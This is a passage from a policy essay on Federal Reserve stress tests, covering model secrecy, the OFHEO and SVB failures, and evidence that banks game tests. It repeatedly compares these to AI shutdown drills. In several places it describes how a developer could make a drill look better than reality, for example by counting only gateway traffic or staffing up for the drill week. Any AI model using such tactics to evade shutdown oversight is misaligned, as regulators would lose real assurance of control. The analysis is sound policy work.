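Barr also expects public comment to work as a "one-way ratchet", because banks will object when a model is too harsh and keep quiet when it is too lenient. There is some early support for this. FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports that six trade associations asked for a milder recession. However, the Fed barely changed its draft, so the pressure had little visible effect on the scenario in the first round.

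The models may also become harder to update. The Fed proposed to seek public comment before any change that would move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or move banks' ratios by an average of 0.1. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hotel vacancies rose beyond anything in the property model's data, and the Fed adjusted the model mid-test to get sensible results. Under the proposal, a similar adjustment would have to wait for public comment if it reached either threshold. In its notice, the Fed acknowledges that the test could become outdated, and cites the published test that regulators once used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

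Barr thought the freeze on buffers showed that this was already happening. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he dissented from the freeze because it left banks with requirements based on old information. This is a fair complaint about 2026, but the freeze was a one-time delay while the Fed revised its models, so it is weak evidence about how the process will run in an ordinary year.

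Some of Barr's objections concern the new equations rather than their publication. He calculated that the revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in 2024 or 2025. The Fed replied that a revised model of banks' income largely cancels this out. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because that model would draw on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make optimistic. The Fed could have made the same changes in secret, and outsiders would then have struggled to criticise them, which weakens the case for secrecy.

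His objection about timing is harder to answer. A regulator that starts with secrecy can always disclose more later, but the Fed could not take back its equations once it had posted them, whatever commenters said.

### When should a regulator hide its model?

In a 2023 *Journal of Finance* paper, Yaron Leitner of Washington University in St. Louis and Basil Williams of New York University gave what they believe is the first formal analysis of whether regulators should reveal their models to banks. The 2020 working-paper version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, quotes a 2016 speech in which Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that full disclosure would lead firms to take risks in areas the test did not capture well. Leitner and Williams also take seriously the banks' complaint that a bank could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly.

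The model has one bank and one regulator. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and it knows the risky asset's value in a crisis, ω. The regulator sees only an imperfect estimate of that value, *s*, which represents the output of the regulator's stress test model. The estimate tends to be higher when the true value is higher.

The bank would like to hold the risky asset whatever its value in a crisis, because other people bear part of the cost if the bank gets into trouble. The regulator wants the bank to hold it only if that value, ω, is high enough.

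In one example, the safe asset always pays $1. The risky one pays $2 in normal times and between $0 and $1 in a crisis. Society suffers an additional loss if a crisis leaves the bank with less than $1. If the chance of a crisis is 20 percent and the social loss is $3.50, the bank expects to gain between 60 and 80 cents by choosing the risky asset. Society can expect to gain only if the risky asset would pay more than 50 cents in a crisis.

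The regulator starts the game by announcing a pass mark and how much of its estimate it will reveal. The bank learns ω, hears whatever the regulator promised to tell it, and picks an asset. A bank with the safe asset always passes, while one with the risky asset passes only if *s* reaches the pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost, *c*, such as a fall in its share price.

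If the regulator reveals *s*, the bank knows whether it will pass. If it will, it takes the risky asset even when it knows that the asset is bad and the regulator's estimate is wrong. This is the gaming that Tarullo and Barr described.

If the regulator keeps *s* secret, the bank has to weigh the gain from passing, *u*(ω), against the cost of failing. It takes the risky asset only if

*chance of passing × u(ω) > chance of failing × c*

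When the details of the stress test are secret, a bank avoids investing in an asset it knows is bad, because the bank would probably fail the test. Secrecy makes the bank use its own knowledge of the asset, which is better than the regulator's. But a bank may also avoid a good asset because the regulator might underestimate it, and society then loses a useful investment.

Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can fix this by lowering the pass mark of the secret test. This reassures banks with good assets, while those with bad assets may still be too worried to try. If the regulator can set the pass mark freely, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure.

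### An example with 100 banks

This example uses illustrative numbers that do not come from the paper. One hundred banks each consider making one risky loan. Fifty of the loans are sound and fifty are bad, and each bank knows which kind its loan is. The regulator's model gives every loan a low, middle or top score. Of the sound loans, 30 score top, 15 middle and 5 low. Of the bad loans, 5 score top, 15 middle and 30 low.

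A cautious bank that passes the stress test earns $6 million from a sound loan and $4 million from a bad one. If it fails, it cancels the loan and loses $10 million. Society gains $10 million from each sound loan that goes ahead and loses $12 million from each bad one.

If the regulator publishes its model, each bank can work out its own score and lends whenever that score is a pass. With a hard test, which only top scores pass, banks make 30 sound loans and 5 bad ones. Society gains $300 million from the sound loans and loses $60 million on the bad ones, for a net gain of $240 million.

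Now suppose the regulator keeps the model secret and the test hard. A bank with a sound loan has a 60 percent chance of passing, so it expects 0.6 × $6 million − 0.4 × $10 million, a loss of $0.4 million, and no bank lends. If the test is still secret but easier, so that middle scores also pass, the same bank has a 90 percent chance of passing and expects to gain $4.4 million, so it lends. A bank with a bad loan has a 40 percent chance of passing and expects to lose $4.4 million, so it doesn't lend. Forty-five sound loans and no bad ones go ahead, and society gains $450 million.

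The easy secret test stops working if banks have more to gain from passing. If a loan that passes earns the bank $25 million when it is sound and $18 million when it is bad, a bank with a bad loan expects to gain $1.2 million from taking the easy test. Every bank with a bad loan therefore takes it, and 20 bad loans pass. The regulator could make the secret test hard again, but that would block 20 sound loans along with the bad ones.

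The regulator can do better by keeping the easy test and telling each bank only whether it got a top score. The 35 banks with top scores all lend, including 5 with bad loans. A bank with a bad loan that learns it is outside the top group has only a one-in-three chance of passing. It would expect to lose about $0.7 million by lending, so it doesn't lend. Banks with sound loans outside the top group still lend, because three-quarters of them pass.

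| What each bank knows | Scores that pass | Social gain, cautious banks | Social gain, greedy banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact score | Top | $240 million | $240 million |
| Its exact score | Middle and top | $210 million | $210 million |
| Nothing | Top | $0 | $300 million |
| Nothing | Middle and top | **$450 million** | $210 million |
| Whether its score is top | Middle and top | $390 million | **$390 million** |

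This matches the paper's account of partial disclosure. When full secrecy would deter bad loans only by failing a great many banks, the regulator can pass more of them and deter the rest with a discouraging message. Leitner and Williams find that secrecy with an easy test is best when the bank's appetite for the risky asset is low, and partial disclosure with a hard test is best when it is high. Three scores are too few to show the harder test, but they show why warning some banks can be worthwhile even though it lets others game the test.

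### How far the theory supports the Fed's critics

The result in favour of secrecy supports Barr only if the regulator can choose the right pass mark. Leitner and Williams also consider a regulator that has to use one pass mark for very different banks. A mark low enough to reassure one bank may tempt another, and if the banks differ enough, full disclosure becomes better than secrecy. The Fed tests 32 banks, from Wall Street trading firms to regional lenders, with the same models and the same 4.5 percent minimum. Whether these banks differ enough to make full disclosure better is an empirical question.

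Partial disclosure also requires the regulator to commit to what it will reveal. If it can't, it may have to choose between telling banks everything and telling them nothing.

The theory doesn't show whether better models favour secrecy or openness either. A more accurate model makes a secret test a stronger deterrent, but it also reduces the regulator's need for the bank's private knowledge, which favours openness. The theory leaves out due process and treats the quality of the model as fixed. If publishing the equations helps outsiders improve them, as the Fed hopes, disclosure has a benefit that the theory omits.

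One of their practical points applies to the compromise the Fed adopted in 2019. They warn that showing how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios could lead banks to hold more similar assets, because banks have an incentive to copy the favourable examples.

The two dangers in the theory have rough equivalents in AI. A developer that knew an exercise would time only its chat app could make that app quick to stop and neglect its agents, much as a bank buys loans whose risk the Fed underestimates. A developer that did not know what would count as failure might avoid useful practices that make shutdown harder, such as offering its model through cloud resellers. The comparison is loose, because a regulator that timed a real shutdown would have less modeling of its own to keep secret, though it would still have to choose what to time and what to count as a pass.

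### Taking the capital requirement out of the test

American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that Barr favours a non-binding test that would not set capital requirements, higher minimum capital for all banks, and supervisors' judgement for the risks of particular banks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, holds a similar view. According to 鲍, Appel wants the Fed to use the test flexibly to find weak points, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections.

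This would remove much of the conflict between secrecy and due process. If a bad result led to questions from a supervisor instead of an automatic requirement, banks would have a weaker claim to see the equations beforehand and less to gain by gaming them. The Fed could also change the scenario and models quickly when a new danger appeared. But supervisors would have to persuade banks to act on the results, or use other powers to compel them. Banks would presumably also resist the higher minimum, which they would have to meet however well they did in the test.

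An AI regulator would face the same choice about what happens after a bad result. A developer that could be fined for a slow shutdown would have good reason to demand the scoring rules in advance. The developer would have less reason to complain if the regulator only gave it a list of faults to fix and a date for the next drill.

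## Tests that missed the failure: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Silicon Valley Bank

A stress test can miss a failing firm whether or not the regulator publishes its equations. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their regulator's test every quarter for six years before the US government had to rescue them in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023, before the Fed had ever tested it. The two cases involved three errors that each need a different remedy: an outdated model, a scenario that nobody used, and a firm that the test did not yet cover.

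### What supervisors mean by model risk

Bank supervisors use "model" for a statistical or economic method that turns data into estimates, such as the Federal Reserve's equation for credit card losses. From 2011, their main guidance on models was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Fed and two other agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, with SR 26-2, the Fed's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may come from decisions based on the output of a model that is wrong, or of one that is sound and accurate but used for a job it doesn't fit.

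The agencies describe three main remedies. Validation checks a model's assumptions, data and limits, normally before anyone relies on it. Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what later happened, and a persistent gap may be a reason to re-estimate or rebuild the model. "Effective challenge" is criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed, since finding a fault doesn't reduce the risk unless someone fixes it.

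The guidance is for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It also doesn't cover models that regulators build for themselves, such as the one at fault in the first case.

### The published test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

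Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the test, which took effect in the third quarter of 2002. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the test's most important part to find out what went wrong.

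Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus another 30 percent to cover management and operational failures. OFHEO ran the test twice, once with a sharp rise in interest rates and once with a sharp fall. It assumed house prices would move as they had in the region around Texas from 1984 to 1993.

A statistical model then estimated how many borrowers would default. In any quarter a borrower can keep paying, default or pay the loan off early, and the model gave the chance of default as

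*e^D ÷ (1 + e^D + e^P)*

where *D* is a score for default and *P* a score for early repayment. Each score is a sum of numbers for the features of the loan, such as its age, its size relative to the price of the house, and the chance that the house is now worth less than the debt. OFHEO estimated these numbers from loans made between 1979 and 1997.

For example, a loan for more than 90 percent of the house's price added 0.233 to *D*, while a loan for 60 percent or less subtracted 1.150. The gap is 1.383, and *e* to the power of 1.383 is about 4, so the first borrower was about four times as likely to default as the second. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model with data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio had risen to 16. OFHEO still used 4 because it never re-estimated the model while the test was in force.

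Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates to separate its errors from those in the scenario. At the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5 percent of the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would default within two years, but about 2 percent did. A year later, the forecast was much the same, but the actual figure was 2.5 percent. Re-estimating the model each quarter cut the errors after 2006 by about half. Adding more variables reduced them further, mostly because of local unemployment and county-level house prices. Adding borrowers' credit scores made little difference, which is surprising because accounts of the crisis often blame careless lending.

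They then ran the whole stress test with each version of the model. The table shows when projected losses on these mortgages would first have exceeded the companies' minimum capital for guarantees, which was 0.45 percent of the loans.

| Version of the model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the house prices that followed 2006 | Projected loss in Q3 2008, OFHEO's house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
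| Never re-estimated | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Q4 2007 | Early 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Q2 2007 | By Q3 2006 | 3.7% |

The government took control of both companies on September 6, 2008, so OFHEO's version would have given a warning in the quarter they failed. The middle row with OFHEO's own house prices is the fairest comparison, because it uses only data available at the time. It gives a warning three quarters earlier. Even that warning might not have saved the companies. Frame and colleagues point out that OFHEO would have had to make them raise a lot of capital quickly or shrink, which could have cut off mortgage lending and made the crisis worse.

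The scenario was also too mild. House prices in OFHEO's scenario fell by 11 percent from peak to trough, while actual prices fell by almost 18 percent. The scenario also had prices rising slightly for the first ten quarters, when new loans become increasingly likely to default.

The test also left out loans the companies had not yet bought. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Under this assumption, even the best version of the model implied that the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital at all if it had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. But in 2002 Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO to leave out future business because any estimate of it would be speculative.

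### Why both companies kept passing

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. The test was too lenient to have much effect. From 2003 to 2007, it never required Freddie Mac to hold capital equal to even 2 percent of its assets, while a simple legal minimum required 3 to 4.5 percent. Some of the reported capital figures were also wrong. After OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts, the revised figures showed that the company had missed the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003.

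When the test began, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, had concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met its standard was "effectively zero". Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still passed comfortably at the end of March 2008, when house prices were already falling. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

OFHEO could have updated its model, but the law made this difficult. The agency had to take public comment on the test and describe it in enough detail for anybody with the data to apply it. Mark Kinsey, then OFHEO's acting director, told Congress in 1999, "The model can't be a black box." He wanted the companies to be able to work out their own requirements in advance. OFHEO therefore published every equation and number, and any material change would have required repeating the whole rulemaking process.

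OFHEO also had reasons to avoid confronting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. When OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial budget for 2005 required that its director be replaced before it could receive the money.

How much publication contributed to the failure is unclear, because a regulator this weak might have left a secret model unchanged too. Kupiec (2018), in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objects to the opposite practice in the bank tests that followed, where regulators kept the details confidential and nobody outside could verify that the models were accurate. OFHEO's critics had the equations, but the companies did not release data on individual loans during those years, so Frame and colleagues had to use a commercial dataset. OFHEO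 thus accepted the main drawback of openness, a model that was hard to change, while outsiders still lacked some of what they needed to check its forecasts.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the tests it had not yet faced

SVB served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised, mostly in accounts too large for deposit insurance to cover fully. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. Securities made up 55 percent of its assets, more than double the share at similar banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2*. When interest rates rose in 2022, these bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits.

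On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure. The actual and expected withdrawals together equaled about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB on March 10.

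Several tests might have given a warning. The table, drawn from the Federal Reserve's review, shows when each applied.

| Test | What it measures | When SVB faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Company-run stress test | Capital in a recession, using the bank's own models | Every year from 2014 to 2018, then no longer required |
| Fed stress test | Capital in a recession, using the Fed's models | First due in 2024 |
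| Internal liquidity stress test | Cash to meet withdrawals, over periods from one night to a year | Quarterly from the third quarter of 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Easily sold assets against 30 days of withdrawals | First due in late 2023, in a reduced form |

SVB's average assets passed the Fed's $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but the rules at the time gave it a long transition period. Under the rules in place before a 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 changes, it would have faced a Fed stress test every year starting in 2020.

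### Why a pass would have meant little

If the Fed had tested SVB in 2022, it would have used the severe scenario in its *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell from about 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent. Short-term rates actually reached about 4 percent by the end of the year, and the ten-year yield was slightly below that.

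A ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year is worth $100 when the yield is 1.5 percent. If the yield drops to 0.75 percent, the bond is worth about $107, but if it rises to 4 percent, the bond is worth about $80. The Fed's worst case for the economy, in which yields fell, would therefore have raised the value of SVB's largest investment, its bonds.

A month before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023) again assumed falling rates, with short-term rates dropping to near zero and the ten-year yield by almost 3.25 percentage points. The Fed had tested banks against rising rates in 2013 and 2015, according to CU Times' *Feds bank tests overlooked risk of rapid rise in interest rates* (2023), and all 31 banks passed the 2015 version. The 2022 market shock also included higher Treasury yields, and in 2023 the Fed added an experimental shock with more inflation. But these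 two shocks applied to the positions of banks with large trading businesses, while SVB's trouble came from bonds it held as investments.

According to an opinion article in Mises Wire, SVB would probably have passed the Fed's test in 2022. That seems right, since its tier 1 capital ratio, a slightly broader measure than the common equity ratio, was 14.9 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the 33 banks that the Fed did test.

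Even a scenario with rising rates might not have changed the result, because SVB could leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital. At the end of 2022 its common equity ratio was 12.1 percent. Counting the losses on bonds it was prepared to sell would have reduced the ratio to 10.4 percent, still well above the 7 percent it needed to avoid limits on dividends. Losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity would still not have counted.

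The Fed's test also measures capital over nine quarters, whereas SVB failed after two days of withdrawals. A bank needs cash or a quick loan to survive a run, however good its capital ratio looked beforehand. Capital and runs are still connected, because depositors run when they fear that losses have used up the bank's capital. In testimony to Congress, Feldberg (2024) called for stress tests that examine funding and solvency together and account for interest rates.

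Liquidity tests came closer to the real problem. SVB repeatedly failed its own from July 2022, but managers and supervisors did not respond adequately. Managers were too slow to arrange more sources of funding, and they switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid part of the shortfall. Supervisors accepted the description of the shortfall as "operational", although it broke the Fed's rules.

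The stricter liquidity rule would have helped only partly. In February 2023 SVB had about 83 percent of the easily sold assets that the full rule would have required, and more than 102 percent of what the reduced version would have required. It would have needed roughly $14 billion more of these assets to meet the full rule, and customers withdrew almost three times that amount on March 9 alone.

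SVB planned to borrow in an emergency, but in 2022 it never tested its ability to borrow from the Fed's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral. When the run came, it did not have the necessary collateral and operating arrangements in place, a problem that an inexpensive drill would have revealed. The Fed thinks better preparation probably wouldn't have saved the bank but could have made its closure more orderly.

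### How far "a stress test is not a forecast" answers the criticism

The Fed says in its scenario documents that the scenarios are not forecasts. They test whether banks could survive a severe recession. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the Fed only for failing to predict how high interest rates would go.

A stress test's scenario may be hypothetical, but its model still has to predict correctly what would happen if the scenario came true. When Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's model the actual house prices and interest rates, its forecasts of defaults were still far too low.

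The reply partly excuses a missing scenario. Frame and colleagues defend OFHEO on similar grounds, arguing that a scenario harsh enough to guarantee that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never failed might have cost more than it was worth. But if a scenario need not be the most likely future, there is little reason to rely on only one kind. In early 2022 inflation was above 8 percent, and the Fed's own baseline, which followed the average private forecast, projected rising interest rates. Yet the Fed set capital requirements using a scenario in which rates stayed low or fell. It did not need unusual foresight to test rising rates as well, which OFHEO had done every quarter.

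The Fed has since planned an exploratory analysis for 2024 that included a recession with high inflation and rising rates, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Federal Reserve Board releases the hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2024), though it would publish only combined results for all the banks. The Fed's review of SVB's failure also suggested reverse stress tests, in which supervisors start from the collapse of a particular bank and work backwards to what could cause it. For SVB, this would have quickly led them to its bonds and uninsured depositors.

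If a test leaves a firm out, it doesn't matter whether the scenario is a forecast. A regulator can defend a size threshold on grounds of cost, and a transition period gives a growing bank time to prepare. But rapid growth was one of SVB's main risks, and the transition period delayed the test until after that growth had damaged the bank.

### The same errors in a shutdown drill

A drill avoids most of OFHEO's modeling problem because an observer can time a real shutdown instead of estimating the result with an equation. The problem returns when the regulator generalises from the result. Suppose a developer runs a close copy of its service on 50 servers and stops it in four minutes. To conclude that the developer could stop the real service in about the same time, the regulator has to assume that thousands of servers, several kinds of chip and a cloud reseller would make little difference.

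A drill result can also go out of date, as OFHEO's numbers did, if the developer later rebuilds its systems. The regulator can check for this with outcomes analysis, by comparing the stop time in the drill with the stop time when the developer next withdraws a model for real. If the drill took ten minutes and the real withdrawal takes over four hours, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, someone should find out whether the engineering or the argument beforehand caused the difference.

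Untested scenarios are probably a bigger danger for drills than for bank tests. A regulator can run only a few drills, because each one takes up staff time and may disrupt customers. If every drill begins with a clear order to stop a named model that behaves normally, developers will get good at that and may still be slow in a case like OpenAI's in July 2026. A regulator could choose scenarios by working backwards from failure, asking the developer's engineers what would be most likely to leave a copy running and writing the scenario around the answer.

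A drill can be too narrow because it leaves out a company, as the Fed's test left out SVB. The Kill Switch Act's revenue test could similarly exempt a fast-growing developer during the months when it has the least practice at stopping its new model. A drill can also be too narrow because it covers only part of a company's service, such as the public chat app.

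## Evidence that banks optimise to the test

A developer could learn to do well in a shutdown drill without getting much better at shutting down its models. Economists have studied how banks have adapted to stress tests since 2009. Some studies find that banks improved their test results more than their safety. Others find that banks did become safer, partly at their borrowers' expense.

### Telling a safer bank from a better result

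Suppose a bank has $12 billion of equity and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12 percent, and wants to show 13 percent at its next test. It could sell $1 billion of new shares. It could let about $8 billion of loans run off before the test date and replace them afterwards. Or it could revise the model that assigns risk weights to its loans, so that the same loans count for about $8 billion less. The regulator would see 13 percent in each case. The share sale makes the bank better able to absorb losses, and the cut in lending helps for only a few weeks. Revising the model makes the bank no stronger, though the new ratio may be more accurate if the old model overstated the risk.

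A bank optimises to the test when it improves what the test measures without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to protect. To detect this, a study has to look beyond the test result to something the bank can't easily adjust, such as how many of its borrowers later default. It also has to estimate what the bank would have done without the test, usually by comparing it with banks or loans that the test didn't cover. Banks raised capital after 2008 for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. If an improvement disappears the next quarter, or is largest where the bank has most to gain, better risk management is unlikely to explain it.

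Few studies do all of this. The sections below group the studies by what the bank changes. The AI equivalents are all inferences from what banks have done.

### Changing the model

Unlike the Fed, the European Banking Authority (EBA) has each bank use its own models to project its losses over three years, under a common scenario and rules. Supervisors compare the projections with their own model's and may ask for changes, and the EBA publishes detailed results. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) used those results to compare 50 banks in the 2014 and 2016 tests.

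The two Fed economists could not see the banks' models, so they estimated them. They worked out how each bank's published loss rates varied with economic growth, inflation and unemployment in the countries where it lent. This gave them approximate 2014 and 2016 models for every bank, and they could run either model on either year's scenario and loans. The table shows the total losses in the adverse scenario.

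| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

Each year's models produced lower losses on the scenario that the banks faced that year. If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in 2016 would have been about a third higher. (A shorter article, *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018), gives a figure of around 28 percent, apparently because it uses logarithmic changes.) The difference equalled 1.7 percent of common equity for an average bank, but 15 percent for the ten banks that gained most from the change in models.

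The pattern across banks is more suspicious than the total. Model changes cut losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most, even after allowing for changes in the riskiness of their loans. If the new scenario raised one bank's losses by 10 percent more than another's, the first bank's model changes tended to cut its losses by about 14 percent more.

Investors don't seem to have believed that the loans had become safer. After the 2016 results came out, banks with larger model-driven cuts in projected losses had higher share returns, but the price of insurance against their default also rose more. Safer loans should have made that insurance cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs think investors expected these banks to face lower capital requirements and pay out more to shareholders.

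The study may exaggerate the effect because its estimated models leave roughly 30 to 40 percent of the variation in loss rates unexplained. If the estimated 2014 model overstates a bank's losses under the 2016 scenario, that scenario will look unusually harsh for the bank, and the bank's new model will look unusually generous. Such errors would produce some of the same pattern without any gaming, though they would not easily explain the market reaction. The 2016 models predicted actual losses about as well as the 2014 models, so the banks did not make their models worse overall.

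In *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, Kok (2018), working at the European Central Bank, reproduced Niepmann and Stebunovs's main result for euro-area banks. In some versions of his analysis, the effect was stronger in the banks' first submissions, before supervisors had challenged them, as one would expect if banks were gaming the test. The gaming effect disappeared when he looked only at how sharply each bank's losses responded to the economy and tried other economic variables, such as property prices. Kok was sympathetic to the finding but doubted that the version he read could support strong conclusions. Niepmann and Stebunovs published a later version in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2024.

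There is stronger evidence that banks understate their risks, but it comes from ordinary capital rules. In 2007 Germany began letting banks use their own estimates of a borrower's chance of default to calculate how much capital to hold against a loan. Only the largest banks did so. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others whose models had not yet been approved.

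*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this to make an unusually clean comparison. Two of these banks might lend to the same manufacturer and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, but the estimate would affect the capital requirement at only one of them. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than the ones that didn't.

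Actual defaults were also well above the estimates. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirements for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. Banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks did for the same firm. Yet banks charged higher interest on the loans with understated risk, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The underreporting may also have distorted competition, because the large banks under the new rules increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the small banks that stayed out.

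This study comes closest to meeting the conditions above, although it covers one country and its data end in 2012. It doesn't show that anyone falsified a number. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the bank's estimate for it barely changed. The gap was largest for loans made after the reform. Perhaps the models became less accurate once capital depended on them, because staff had less reason to record bad news about a borrower when the model did not require it. The study allows for other explanations, but under all of them the rule left banks less able to absorb losses than the regulator intended.

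Research on other countries has found similar behaviour. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite Plosser and Santos, who found that US banks with little capital gave lower risk estimates for large shared loans. They also cite Begley and colleagues, who found that after a bank's equity fell, its reports of its own trading risks became less informative the next quarter. *Banks’ Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) uses data on how banks revised their risk models to show that the penalties for poor models are too weak to stop misreporting.

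An AI developer would have the same opportunity if the regulator let it calculate its own stop time. Suppose a cloud reseller handles a fifth of the model's traffic and takes three hours to stop. A developer that counts only the requests through its own gateway could report that all activity ended in ten minutes. It might believe this if its engineers had built their dashboard around the gateway for reasons unrelated to the test.

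### Changing the balance sheet on the test date

A bank may look strong only around the test date. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests*, compared US banks that the Fed tested with banks that it didn't. The tested banks raised their capital ratios more than the untested banks did in the quarter the test used as its starting point, then reversed the increase in later quarters. They also cut their dividends more, which does help a bank retain capital.

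The reversal is hard to reconcile with a lasting improvement in safety, and it fits the research on gaming that the Fed cited in its proposal. But the banks in the test are much larger than the others, and large banks may have other reasons for their ratios to rise and fall during the year. The Fed's new test date of September 30 should provide a further check. If the temporary increase in capital also moves to September, the test is very probably the cause.

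A developer that knew a drill would take place in the second week of March could put its best engineers on every shift that week. It could also postpone software updates, ask customers to pause long agent tasks, and keep the reseller's engineers on the phone. The observer would record an excellent stop time, but the regulator would learn little from it about how quickly the developer could stop its model on a Sunday morning in June.

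Some of this preparation would be a lasting improvement rather than gaming. If an engineer tried the shutdown command in February, found that it failed at one data center and repaired it, the repair would still be there in June, but the extra staff would be gone. Similarly, a bank that raises capital by selling shares before a test still has that capital afterwards, whereas a bank that only delays its lending can resume it once the test is over.

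### Moving activity to where the test does not look

A bank can also improve its result by giving up business that the test penalises, which another lender may then take over. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* describes research finding that the banks most affected by stress tests reduced their credit to small businesses, but the total did not fall, so other lenders must have made up the difference. Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that smaller banks gained market share in places that had relied on the tested banks, and that the tested banks' cuts fell mainly on riskier borrowers.

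Each tested bank therefore became safer, but some of the risk moved to banks that the Fed doesn't test. That may be an improvement, because a small bank may know its local borrowers better and its failure would do less damage than a large bank's. The research shows that lending moved, but not that banks moved it to make their test results look better.

Risk can also build up inside the tested banks. Using data on individual loans, Bräuning and Fillat (2021) found in *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* that the largest US banks cut back on the loans that added most to their losses in the test. A summary of the full study, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, warns more tentatively that the banks may have built up risks common to the whole banking sector as they rebalanced their portfolios. Barr feared that publishing the Fed's models could have a similar effect.

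There is thus less evidence of deliberate hiding for this channel than for the first two. But an AI regulator would have reason to worry even if nobody intended to deceive it. Suppose a developer builds a fast switch only for the products that the drill covers, and its biggest agent customers move to a reseller that the drill leaves out, perhaps for a better price. The developer's measured stop time will improve while the same agents keep running through the reseller.

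### Learning a predictable test

A firm can also learn what will be on a test if the test hardly changes from year to year. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) studied the 18 banks that went through the Fed's tests in 2012, 2013 and 2014. They compared each bank's projected losses on each type of loan with the previous year's projections. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013, and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014.

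Much of that is due to bank size, since JPMorgan Chase will lose more on credit cards than a small lender in any recession. Loss rates, which are losses divided by the amount lent, remove this effect, and their correlations were lower, at 0.58 and 0.74. One extreme figure for Goldman Sachs pulled both down, and without it they were 0.84 and 0.90. Losses were far more predictable for some types of loan than for others. Between 2013 and 2014 the correlation was 0.98 for credit cards but only 0.41 for second mortgages.

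In 2014 the Fed published results for two scenarios, one worse than the other. For nearly every bank, the loss rates in the worse scenario were close to a straight-line function of those in the milder one, even though each scenario consisted of 252 numbers and the two could have hit quite different parts of a bank's business. Bank of America's loss rates were a little more than 25 percent higher in the worse scenario across all seven types of loan. The second scenario therefore added very little information. Investors may not have learned much from the results either, since the banks' share prices the next day showed no significant relation to their reported losses.

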